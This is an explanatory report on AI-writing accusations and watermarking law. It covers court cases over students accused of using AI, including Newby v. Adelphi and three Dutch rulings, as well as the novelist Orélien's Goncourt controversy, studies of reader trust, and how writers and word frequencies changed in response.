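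California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it. Companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and put disclosures in generated pictures, video and audio. The Act exempts services that provide only video games, television, films or similar material that users did not create. TechInformed notes that the Act's definition of these AI systems includes text generators, but its duties do not extend to text. California therefore doesn't require ChatGPT or Claude to watermark an essay. Claude watermarks text there anyway, because Anthropic had no durable way to limit its watermark to Europe.

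## Newby v. Adelphi University and other student cases

Few teachers can test an essay for a watermark, so many accusations against students are still based on style and detector scores. One of the best-documented cases involves Orion Newby, who was a first-year student at Adelphi University on Long Island, New York, in 2024.

### The essay

Newby has autism and, according to his mother, language and auditory processing disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. He joined Bridges, Adelphi's paid support programme for students with such conditions. In November 2024, after working with a Bridges tutor on an essay about Christianity and Islam, he submitted it to his history professor, Micah Oelze, who gave it a zero.

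Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI, the highest score Oelze had ever seen. Newsday reports that he did not consider the score conclusive by itself. He also thought the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, and cited phrases such as "apostolic journeys". It strayed from the focus of the course, left out required details, referred to works he hadn't assigned and lacked the voice he associated with Newby. His syllabus prohibited AI tools even for brainstorming.

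The contrast with Newby's usual voice was potentially useful evidence, but he had tutors at Adelphi and at home who, his mother says, went over his essays sentence by sentence to find better wording. Such help could make his prose more advanced and less like him without any AI. "Apostolic journeys" is an unremarkable phrase in an essay about Christianity. The missing details and unassigned works might be explained by a chatbot, or by help from someone who hadn't attended the classes.

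Newby and Oelze disagree about what Newby said when they met on 20 November. Oelze reported that Newby denied using AI to write the essay but said he had used Grammarly, which corrects grammar and can also generate text. Newby says he told Oelze that tutors had helped with his grammar. Even Oelze's account doesn't show whether Grammarly generated any of the essay.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. These results contradict Turnitin's but don't disprove it, because their weight depends on how often each tool misses AI text, and the family could choose which results to submit. Newby's autism doesn't settle whether Turnitin was wrong either, since researchers have not yet established whether current detectors misjudge autistic writers.

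### The refused appeal

Oelze reported Newby on the day of their meeting and recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity. On 3 December Michael LaCombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, told Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or Adelphi would put a hold on his registration. The university called this penalty "nondisciplinary", but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

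The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's team to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. He advised Newby to reply briefly to LaCombe that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Newby asked for an appeal, objecting that he had received neither a fair hearing nor an adviser of his choice. LaCombe refused, explaining that a group of faculty had reviewed Oelze's evidence and found it sufficient.

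### What the court decided

Newby sued in July 2025 in the Supreme Court of Nassau County. Despite its name, this is a New York state trial court, so reports that call the outcome a federal ruling are wrong. The court could decide only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily and whether it had substantially followed its own rules, not who wrote the essay.

On 28 January 2026 the judge, Randy Sue Marber, ruled for Newby in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). She found that Oelze's email undermined his own accusation, which left both the violation report and the refused appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Newby's lawyers read the email as a disavowal of the accusation, but it could also be read as advice about what to put in a reply. Marber did not choose between these readings and held only that the email weakened the case "at a minimum".

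Marber's other grounds were procedural. Adelphi argued that only its academic integrity code applied, but she held that its general conduct code also applied. That code entitles students to an adviser and requires findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning guilt must be more likely than not. Newby had no chance to consult an adviser of his choice, and LaCombe had not considered the two favourable detector results. LaCombe had also handled the appeal against his own decision, which in Marber's view made the right to appeal meaningless.

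Marber annulled the finding, rescinded the sanction and ordered Adelphi to expunge Newby's record. She denied his other requests, including repayment of his tuition fees.

The judgment contains no finding about who wrote the essay. But CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby did not use AI, and that he proved the essay was all his own work. Kovac (2026) makes a similar claim in *Judge exonerates Adelphi student previously accused of plagiarism by professor*. Newby may well have written every word, but Marber could have issued the same ruling for a student who had used AI if the university had ignored its own rules.

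Lawyers have read the ruling more cautiously. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* treats it as a lesson in fair procedure and advises schools to assign appeals to someone who had no part in the first decision. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn schools' decisions about academic integrity.

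### Appeals in Minnesota and Houston

The law firm Steptoe contrasts Newby's case with that of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled for allegedly using AI in an exam. Yang's professor relied on differences from Yang's earlier writing and on ideas the course had not covered, rather than on a detector. Oelze had offered much the same kind of evidence alongside his Turnitin score, but Yang's penalty was far heavier than Newby's. A federal court nevertheless dismissed Yang's lawsuit in October 2025, because the university had given him detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence, and an appeal.

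Yang also lost in the Minnesota Court of Appeals. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), he complained that the university had interrupted him, limited his cross-examination and admitted unreliable evidence, including an AI-probability score. Like Marber, the judges reviewed how a university had reached its decision. The result in court can therefore depend on whether the hearing was fair rather than on how strong the student's defence was.

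At the University of Houston-Downtown, the department chair signs the first decision and the dean's office rules on any appeal, according to a university form. In October, Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a student there had successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work. The student succeeded without going to court, but a successful appeal does not by itself prove that the student wrote the work.

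In an earlier case at the same university, Leigh Burrell, a computer science student, received a zero for a mock cover letter after Turnitin flagged it. The letter was worth 15% of her grade in a required writing course. The evidence was better in her case: The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) reports that her Google Docs history showed her drafting and revising the letter over two days. She appealed and got her grade back.

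### Three Dutch students

In the summer of 2026 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education disputes, ruled on three cases in which the main issue was false references. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes all three.

The student who won studied marketing at the University of Groningen. His thesis listed sources that did not exist, which he admitted immediately. He said he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise a finished bibliography and that it had introduced the errors.

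An anonymised decision with matching facts, the University of Groningen's *CBE Z26002057 Fraude*, shows why the university did not believe him. The exam board had annulled his thesis results, excluded him from the thesis course for a year and made him ineligible to graduate with distinction. In March 2026 the university's appeals board upheld all three penalties. It held that the main text also relied on invented sources, and that last-minute tidying could not explain the incorrect references because a draft from 2 June 2025, two weeks before the final version, already contained some.

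The Council of State disagreed. Its judge took the unusual step of searching online for three sources that the main text cited but the bibliography lacked. For each, he found a suitable publication by the right author from the right year. The student could also produce an earlier version of the bibliography without invented sources. According to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026), the court ruled on 12 August that the university should have had doubts. A lecturer could lower the student's mark for carelessness, but the exam board could not punish him for fraud. The student had acknowledged using AI, and the dispute was over whether that use was fraudulent.

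A master's student at Erasmus University in Rotterdam lost her case. Her programme allowed AI only if students declared their prompts and what they had used from the answers. She submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another. She had also asked ChatGPT to compile her bibliographies from scratch, whereas the Groningen student had asked it to rearrange his. She argued that her main text was accurate, but the court held that a bibliography is fully part of the work.

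The third student, from Maastricht, denied using AI at all. Three of her four literature reviews for a law course contained wrong years, titles, page numbers and journal names. She said that a poor internet connection had forced her to work from memory and incomplete notes, and that she had dyslexia. She gave the court her notes to show where the mistakes came from, but the judge could not find the mistakes in them. The court acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence but upheld the finding because it considered fraud the best explanation.

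The Dutch court requires proof of fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", a higher standard than Adelphi's preponderance of the evidence. If one essay in ten is AI-written, evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 9 makes guilt more likely than not. Reaching 95% certainty, one possible reading of the Dutch standard, requires a ratio of 171. The Maastricht student's references might have been strong enough evidence to reach that ratio, but only after her own explanation had failed.

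### The Dubai dismissal

A master's student in Dubai lost his place on a course in international dispute resolution law. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that the university accused the student in December 2023. An investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded that AI had generated parts of his thesis and that he had copied other material without acknowledgement. The student sued for reinstatement and 100,000 dirhams in compensation.

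The student argued that AI detectors are unreliable. On 29 October 2026 Dubai's Court of Cassation ruled that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence. An expert appointed by a lower court had found that the thesis cited judicial rulings that did not exist or that the student had misrepresented. He objected that the expert should not have examined the thesis's content, but the court considered the content relevant to the integrity of the work.

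Invented court rulings make a stronger case for punishment than style does, because a law student who made them up without a chatbot would also have committed misconduct. They are more limited as evidence of who wrote the text. The Groningen thesis, for example, had invented sources in its bibliography, although the student had apparently written the argument himself.

### What separated the outcomes

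| Student | Main evidence against the student | The student's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newby, Adelphi | Turnitin score, style and content | Other detectors, the professor's email, unfair procedure | Finding annulled |
| Yang, Minnesota | Style and ideas not taught in class | Unfair procedure, unreliable evidence | Expulsion upheld |
| Burrell, Houston-Downtown | Turnitin flag | Editing history | Grade restored |
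| Groningen | Invented references | Earlier bibliography, real sources in the text | Cleared of fraud |
| Rotterdam | Invented references, missing declaration | The main text was accurate | Sanction upheld |
| Maastricht | Faulty references | Notes that did not contain the errors | Sanction upheld |
| Dubai | Nonexistent court rulings, copied passages | Detectors are unreliable | Dismissal upheld |

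Burrell and the Groningen student had records of their work that supported their explanations. The Maastricht student also offered a record of her work, but it counted against her. The student in Dubai challenged the detector but had no good explanation for the false rulings. Newby and Yang faced similar evidence, and the quality of their universities' procedures strongly influenced the outcomes.

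These cases are not a fair sample of accusations. Students who accept a workshop or a lower grade as a penalty, whether guilty or not, never appear in law reports, and many families could not afford to sue as Newby's parents did.

### What an accusation costs

Newby's penalty was a short workshop, and it took 14 months from the original report to overturn it. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. They felt they had no choice, because another false accusation could have led to expulsion. Even a penalty that looks trivial to a university can be serious for a student who expects to keep writing in the same style, with the same tutors, for three more years.

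Newby at first thought he would be arrested, and he later told CBS News that he had felt as if his life was over. Before the accusation, he had told Oelze that he was working longer hours while his grades fell. When a student in that position is accused, the accuser treats the extra work as evidence of cheating. An accusation can also make accepting help risky. A British student whose complaint appears in the *Case Summaries* of the OIA, which adjudicates student complaints, faced findings of AI use and collusion, and said that the university had misunderstood the role of an external tutor. The OIA partly upheld the complaint.

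Delay can harm a student more than the formal penalty. The university had backdated the Groningen student's one-year exclusion, so it amounted to half an academic year. However, he did not win his case until almost 11 months after the exam board's decision. A dispute at Tilburg University over plagiarism, not AI, suggests what such a delay may be worth. According to Linthorst (2026), in *Student eist 20 duizend euro van Tilburg University*, a wrongful accusation set an international student back by nearly a year, and he is claiming €20,000.

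Some accusations affect a whole class. In 2023 a professor at Texas A&M University-Commerce questioned whether graduating students had used ChatGPT. The university denied reports that anyone had failed or been unable to graduate, but some students received a temporary "incomplete" grade while the professor investigated. The university soon cleared several of them.

How often this happens is harder to establish. A survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, cited by Newsday, found that 73% of college professors had dealt with academic integrity issues involving AI. That shows how common suspicion is, but not how many students were accused or how many of them were innocent. Even a count of students who were later cleared would be a poor measure of false accusations, because it would include guilty students who won on procedure and leave out innocent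 ones who never appealed.

### The universities' side

Universities also do harm when they miss cheating. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, warned in Newsday that it would be counterproductive if students learned they could use AI, get perfect grades and escape punishment. Honest students would then compete for jobs and scholarships against people who had not done the work. Some teachers think their universities are too lenient. KPRC AM 950's *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026) reports an economics professor's complaint that his university would have ignored AI cheating on a midterm if he had not made it public.

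Teachers must usually decide with little evidence or time. Britt Paris, who chairs a committee on AI at the American Association of University Professors, told Newsday that many part-time lecturers earn about $2,000 per class, and that AI has greatly increased their workload. Oelze later wrote to Newby that professors were struggling to tell AI use from the generic style that students absorb online.

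Some teachers try to detect AI use by embedding prompts in their exams instead of judging style. In *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm* (Michelle, 2026), a professor says that a prompt he embedded in a summer exam exposed 32 students. Such a prompt can produce strong evidence if a chatbot would follow it and a person reading the question would have no reason to.

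Some universities question the student about the work. In one case at Maastricht University, the exam board argued that a student wrote far better than she spoke and could not explain key concepts in her own text. Questioning is more informative than a detector score, but people forget what they have written. The OIA upheld a complaint from a student who had failed an oral examination about their coursework. The student said a long delay since submission had affected their memory, and that they had thought Grammarly was allowed because English was not their first language.

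James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, argues that the acceptable rate of false accusations depends on the penalty. If suspected students only have to redo the assignment under supervision, innocent ones will do well and lose little. When the penalty is severe, or students have no chance to redo the work, he thinks detectors may do too much harm. Newby had offered to rewrite his essay. But he usually spent hours revising with tutors, so an essay he wrote alone in an exam room might have been much worse than the original even if he had never used a chatbot.

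## Novelists and other writers accused of using AI

Unlike students, who can usually appeal to someone at their university, professional writers accused of using AI often have no way to appeal, because a prize jury, publisher or agent can drop a book without a hearing. One of the most prominent cases is that of Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born novelist who lives in Quebec. People still dispute whether AI wrote any of his novel.

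### The charge against Thélyson Orélien

Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), follows a history teacher who flees the violence of Port-au-Prince and emigrates to Canada. Le Nouvelliste's *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the 2026 Goncourt Prize* (2026) describes it as the greatest success of its Quebec publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, since the company was founded in 1963. Grasset published the novel in France on 19 August 2026. On 2 September it was one of 16 novels longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize.

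In the week of 21 September, an anonymous X account called Balance ton Claude (roughly, "Expose your Claude") alleged that AI had written the novel "almost entirely". Its evidence came from the detector Pangram. *I didn't use AI to write my novel* (Nwafor, 2026) quotes the account as saying it tested passages from different parts of the book and always got "100 per cent AI". The account made the accusation on the day Orélien won another French award, the Prix du roman Fnac.

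Orélien denied it and said he was compiling a file with both publishers to prove that he had written the book. Grasset called the allegations "atrociously injurious". Boréal also defended him at first, according to Noovo Info's *Thélyson Orélien* (2026). On 23 September, the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* reported that articles published under his name between 2012 and 2014 resembled earlier work by other people. Boréal then said it was taking the allegations "very seriously" and suspended promotion of the novel.

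The president of the Académie Goncourt, Philippe Claudel, initially urged caution and told franceinfo that he always gave writers the benefit of the doubt. On 25 September, at most four days after the first post, the academy removed the novel from the longlist. In a statement quoted in Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), it described the book as "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence".

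### What the detector results are worth

Pangram flagged none of the 99 established writers in Epoch AI's test, so its result for Orélien is serious evidence. But with only 99 writers tested, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If AI wrote one novel in ten and Pangram flagged all of those, plus 3% of the novels by people, 79% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged 0.3% of the novels by people, 97% would be correct. Neither false-positive rate necessarily applies to a Haitian novelist writing in French.

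Testing several passages does little to remove this doubt, because a detector may misjudge the same writer repeatedly.

The number of books the account tested also matters. By mid-October, it said it had found two more authors who had used AI. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would wrongly flag about one or two out of 500 human-written novels, and if only the flagged titles were published, readers wouldn't know how many others had been tested. Pangram's maker told reporters he had no doubt there was AI in Orélien's text, although he acknowledged that the analysis was statistical and left some uncertainty.

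The early coverage reported that other detectors gave conflicting results, but in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) Claudel says that the results all pointed the same way, whichever detector one used. That agreement is weaker evidence if the detectors included any of the free tools that flag nearly everything.

Orélien attributes his style to a Haitian and Caribbean tradition in which images, repetition and rhythm carry "a living word". He said people could discuss his style, but treating these devices as proof of AI had nothing to do with literary criticism. Paul Graham's Nigerian critics made a similar argument about "delve". This argument is a good answer to readers who suspected Orélien because of his repetitions, but it is harder to apply to Pangram because nobody can see which features led to its score. Orélien's explanation could be tested by running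 Pangram on Caribbean novels in French from before ChatGPT. If it flagged many of them, his explanation would become much more likely.

L'Internaute's *Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir eu recours à l'IA* (2026) reports that Pangram also gave a verdict on some of his early work. A flag on anything he published before ChatGPT would show that the software misreads his prose. A "human" verdict would be less informative, partly because articles differ from novels. If he copied some of those early texts, that verdict may also be about someone else's writing.

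### The plagiarism and the missing early drafts

On 13 October Orélien made a longer statement, which Fragasso-Marquis (2026) reports in *Utilisation de l'IA*. He admitted putting his name to texts that were not his, including material from *Le Matin des magiciens*, a book by Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier. He called this an unacceptable error of his youth, but argued that it could not "take the place of proof" against the novel. He insisted that no sentence in the novel came from a machine. He said he had begun it in 2017 and delivered a first draft in 2019.

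The plagiarism is a reason to be wary of his unsupported word. But it is weak evidence that he used AI to write the novel, since he would have been in his mid-twenties when the articles appeared, and copying an article is different from generating a book. Claudel cited both accusations in defending the removal, so it is unclear what the academy would have done about a detector score alone.

A copy of the 2019 draft could have settled much of the dispute, because it would predate ChatGPT by three years. Boréal could not supply one, and said the next day that it had only Orélien's word for the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, when its staff received it. It still kept the book on sale and argued that a publisher should stand by its authors instead of policing them or demanding proof.

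Three days later, news broke that Orélien had stopped gathering evidence. Boréal told the Canadian Press that it respected the decision but would have preferred definitive answers (Glorieux, 2026, *Allégations d'IA*). The decision is awkward for Orélien because he had publicly promised a file, but he may have had no early drafts, or lost them, or concluded that nothing would convince his accusers. In his statement, he had described the experience as cruel and said that attributing his text to a machine called into question his humanity as well as his ability as a writer.

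### Traces in the files

Boréal changed its position on 21 October. It announced that AI had played a part in writing the novel, although Orélien had assured it otherwise, and ended its relationship with him. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Nacer, 2026) reports that Boréal had collected the working versions of the book and commissioned an outside analysis. The analysis found "traces of AI tags in the metadata", the information a file stores besides its visible text.

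Unlike Pangram's score, a tag can record something that happened to a file, however the prose sounds, as the stray ChatGPT codes on Wikipedia do. This evidence also came from a publisher with good reason to hope for the opposite result, since the novel was its biggest success.

But a tag may not show what the AI did, as Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*. A writer might leave one by pasting in a generated chapter or the answer to a question about Port-au-Prince. Correction software might also leave one. Orélien denies using AI in his writing but says he used it for research, according to Dancey-Downs in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. Research notes copied into a working file could explain some kinds of tag but not others. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the tags were, which versions contained them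 and whether the affected passages reached the printed book.

The traces therefore make it much more likely that AI was involved at some stage, but they are weaker evidence for the original allegation that it wrote almost the entire novel.

Philippe Jaenada, who won the same prize, used AI in his novel to "play with" the reader, according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026). The phrase "used AI" can cover both a novelist who openly discusses a literary game and one accused of passing off a machine's book as his own. Their positions are very different, even if a detector would flag a passage by either.

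### Jamir Nazir's acquittal

Jamir Nazir, another Caribbean writer, had faced a similar accusation earlier in 2026. He was a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the British magazine *Granta* published his story "The Serpent in the Grove". Suspicious readers picked out odd sentences, such as "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men".

A strange metaphor is poor evidence of AI use, since either a chatbot or a person with an unusual imagination might produce it. The Commonwealth Foundation investigated, said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI, and then named him the overall winner. *Granta* decided to stop entering publishing partnerships in which it had no editorial control.

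Two cases with very different outcomes are too few to show that readers or detectors treat Caribbean writers unfairly, but they do show that much depends on the organisation that handles the accusation. The Commonwealth Foundation completed an investigation before it made its final award, whereas the Académie Goncourt removed Orélien's novel within days, almost four weeks before Boréal announced what it had found in the files. Dancey-Downs nevertheless compares the accusation to a scarlet letter that writers will find hard to remove, whether or not they used AI.

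### What drafts can establish

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens says she has drafts and notes for her novel. Her agent still withdrew it in November 2026, amid suspicion that she had used AI. Her case raises the question of what a writer's records can prove:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A copy dated before ChatGPT's release | ChatGPT did not write the sentences in it | Who wrote anything added later |
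| A continuous version history | When each passage appeared and how it changed | Whether the writer was typing out a chatbot's text |
| Separate saved drafts | The text changed between versions | Whether a person or a model made the changes |
| Handwritten notes | The writer planned or researched the book | Who wrote the finished sentences |
| A long conversation with an editor | The writer knows the book and can explain choices in it | Whether a model supplied the first version |

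A writer's best evidence is a record that somebody else holds. An email to a friend with a chapter attached has a date that the writer can't easily alter. A folder of drafts on the writer's own computer is weaker evidence, because a model can produce a clumsy "first draft" of a finished chapter in seconds. Faking a novel's whole development, with abandoned subplots and plausible changes of mind, would take far more effort.

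The value of drafts as evidence also depends on how many honest writers keep them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a novelist used AI to write a book. If 90% of honest novelists and 30% of those who used AI could produce convincing drafts, producing them would lower that probability to 25%, and failing to produce them would raise it to 88%. Failing to produce drafts is stronger evidence than producing them in this example because nearly every honest writer has them.

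But many novelists overwrite the same file for years. If only half of honest novelists could produce drafts, a missing draft would raise the probability only to 58%. Nobody seems to know the real percentages, so it is hard to say how much Orélien's missing 2019 draft should count against him.

Even good drafts may not help an accused writer, because the people who decide often have concerns other than who wrote the book. An agent, who has to persuade editors to buy it, might believe her client completely and still expect every editor to search the author's name, find the accusation and decline. Reading several drafts of a novel also takes days, while anyone can understand a detector score of 100% at once.

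A doctoral student at SMU lost a book deal reported to be worth more than $2 million. A publisher about to spend that much may consider even a modest chance of a scandal too great a risk. The Authors Guild's position is that a publisher can't cancel a contract because of a detector score alone. This protects authors who have already signed a contract, but is less help to a writer whose agent withdraws the book beforehand.

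In March 2026 Britain's Society of Authors launched a "Human Authored" logo for books, which shows that the author has declared the work human-written. The new Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a French prize for fiction written by LLMs, requires more than a declaration from entrants, who must submit their prompts and describe their process to document that an LLM did the writing.

### How readers value a text they think is by AI

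Writers can lose readers' trust without losing a prize or a contract. Researchers have measured this loss by showing people the same work with different accounts of its origin.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which readers rated creative writing. On average, they rated a text about 6% lower when they believed that AI had been involved. The penalty persisted despite various attempts to reduce it. It is small, but a prize jury compares many good books, so it may be enough to eliminate one.

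In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann examined trust in the person instead of the quality of the work. Their thirteen experiments covered professors, managers, analysts and artists, among others, as well as investment funds. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing about it. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that the audience no longer sees the work as done in a proper and accepted way. The drop in trust was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

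In their last experiment, people who disclosed their own AI use lost trust, but those exposed by a third party lost more. An innocent writer who faces a believable public accusation may therefore suffer the larger loss. This is an inference, because Schilke and Reimann told participants that AI had been used, whereas the public usually hears both an accusation and a denial.

*AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), an older study by Jakesch, French and colleagues, examined how suspicion of AI use affects trust. Participants read profiles of Airbnb hosts. Those who believed that AI had written all of the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who believed that people had written them all. Those who believed they were seeing a mixture trusted hosts less if they suspected AI had written the profile. Suspicion alone lowered trust, since the profiles were the same. A novelist's situation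 is closer to the mixture, because readers assume that people wrote most other books.

Readers' stated preference for human writing may not match their behavior. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote a short story and half of the participants were told that it was by a human author. Those who knew that ChatGPT wrote it rated the story lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and time to read the ending as the others were.

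Noovo Info first reported that sales of Orélien's novel had risen after the accusation, presumably because of the publicity. By mid-October Boréal confirmed that they had slowed, though it gave no figures and was waiting for a new printing. The plagiarism and the lost prize nomination could also have put buyers off, so it's impossible to tell from the sales how much the suspicion of AI hurt him.

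### Clarkesworld and the editors' side

Editors have good reason to be suspicious. Neil Clarke runs *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that accepts stories from anyone. In February 2023 he closed it to submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and about 700 legitimate ones in less than three weeks. In his blog post *A Concerning Trend* (2023), he blamed much of the increase on people who promoted chatbots as a way to make easy money.

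*Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions the following month. It banned people who sent it machine-written work, but reading such stories takes time that editors would otherwise spend on new writers. Clarke saw problems with using detectors, which missed some machine-written stories and flagged some human ones. He also saw a problem with blocking submissions from the countries that sent the most spam, because that would have shut out legitimate authors who lived there.

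Clarke's rule for doubtful cases is to reject the story without accusing the writer. An editor can turn down a story for any reason, without proof. Suppose *Clarkesworld* had room to buy seven of the 700 legitimate submissions and wrongly suspected 5% of them all. Public accusations would harm 35 innocent writers. If the magazine quietly rejected their stories instead, very few of them would lose a sale, because it was going to turn down 99% of the stories anyway. If its mistakes were unrelated to quality, it would reject a story it would otherwise have bought about once in every three such months.

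A writer whose work is silently rejected on suspicion of AI use can't answer the suspicion, and an editor who was wrong never finds out. If several magazines rely on the same detector, they may all reject the same few writers, who won't know why.

The rule is also harder to follow once an accusation is public. The Académie Goncourt removed Orélien's novel from its longlist less than two weeks before 6 October, when it was due to cut the list from 16 novels to eight. It could have waited and dropped the book then, without giving a reason. Many people would still have taken the omission as a verdict, but the academy would not have declared, before anyone had examined his files, that a machine had probably written most of the novel.

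## How people change their writing to avoid suspicion

Some writers try to prevent an accusation by changing how they write. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience in nonfiction, began doing so after a prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample as machine-generated. McGraw answered that she had written it herself, but she considered the job minor and did not argue further.

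The client paid for the samples and then hired someone else to write the full book proposal. McGraw believes she lost the work because of the flags. The client told NPR that she had screened the sample but chose the other writer for experience and fit, not because of the results.

McGraw now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, and sometimes leaves out a comma, hoping the inconsistency will look human. She has also given up the em dash, which she learned in journalism school and had used for decades. She doesn't know what triggered the flags, so she may have dropped habits that didn't cause them. The flags may also not be the reason she lost the job.

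### Editors and students

Sometimes writers change their prose because an editor asks them to. According to Newser's *AI Is Stealing Our Em Dashes*, one editor told the writer James Shackell to remove every em dash. In *What the AI inquisition means for writers*, Hogan (2026) describes being asked to rewrite an essay for a website she had contributed to for several years, after Pangram flagged it as 20% AI. She lowered the score, but some of her sentences became shorter and, in her view, sloppier. The essay also moved away from the house style the website was paying her to match.

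Other writers change their style before anyone complains. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI detectors can’t solve the problem they were built for*, a journalist describes starting to delete em dashes about 18 months earlier, even from text written without AI, because readers might wonder about them.

Students describe similar pressure. In a comment on Dead Language Society, a newsletter about language, one student says they "had to hold back" in a final dissertation in case the examiners suspected AI. *ai detection pushed my students to use ai*, an essay by a teacher, describes a student who had just changed colleges, where no professor knew her confident style. Her fear of being suspected of using AI led her to ask Google's Gemini what makes instructors suspicious, and then to use it for her coursework, although she told the teacher that she felt she was cheating.

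### What surveys measure

In a survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK, 42% said that fear of being accused of cheating put them off using AI, according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026). HEPI's own report on the survey, *Gen AI Survey 2026*, recommends clear rules for each assessment, partly because of students' anxiety about false accusations.

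Studiosity's *report from 10k students in the crossfire* covers 10,330 students in several countries and found that 77% of those who used AI were anxious about being wrongly flagged. Studiosity commissioned the polling from YouGov (Times Higher Education, *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students*, 2026) and, as a student support company, has a commercial interest in the subject. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that students often worried about being falsely flagged when it had never happened to them.

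One student told Studiosity about avoiding certain words, phrases and persuasive techniques. But none of these percentages measures how many people have changed their style, since a student may worry about detectors without writing any differently.

### The fall of "delve"

Word counts offer more direct evidence. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1.29 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, other researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm", and "delve" was becoming notorious around the same time. These words became less common from April, while "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common.

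Later data show the same split. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examines the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23.

*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts containing various words in journals from the publisher MDPI:

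| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| robust | 1.7% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The decline of "delve" doesn't mean that researchers gave up chatbots. According to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), 20 words that AI favours together made up 0.254% of the words in the main text of arXiv papers in 2025, up from 0.110% in 2015.

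### Three explanations

People may have stopped using "delve" in their own prose or started deleting it from AI drafts, or newer models may produce it less often.

The first explanation can account for only a small part of the fall in papers. If people's own use of "delve" at CHI stayed at the 2022 rate, it made up 0.07 of the 0.64 uses per 10,000 words in 2024, or 11%. Even if all those authors had dropped the word, the rate would still have been 0.57. Most of the uses that disappeared must therefore have been in text that a model had helped to write.

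Geng and Trotta favour the second explanation, that authors kept using LLMs but removed or rejected the notorious words. They argue mainly from timing. The fall began in April 2024, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May, and they reason that a new model would have taken longer still to affect published abstracts. They also point out that "significant" is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and that their own paper identifying it had attracted far fewer citations than the papers that identified "intricate". The timing is good evidence about how the fall began, although OpenAI also updates its models between major releases. It provides little evidence about the following two years.

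Kosch and colleagues favour newer models as the explanation, because authors who were hiding AI use should have removed "underscore" as well. Those authors may not have known that "underscore" was also a sign of AI use, but other evidence supports Kosch and colleagues. In Juzek and Ward's counts, GPT-4o mini used "delve" 81% less often than GPT-3.5 did but "underscore" far more often, so a change of model could lower one and raise the other without any editing. Authors avoiding well-known AI words also would not explain why "crucial" fell in MDPI's abstracts while "enhance" rose, since Geng and Trotta had named both in the same 2024 paper.

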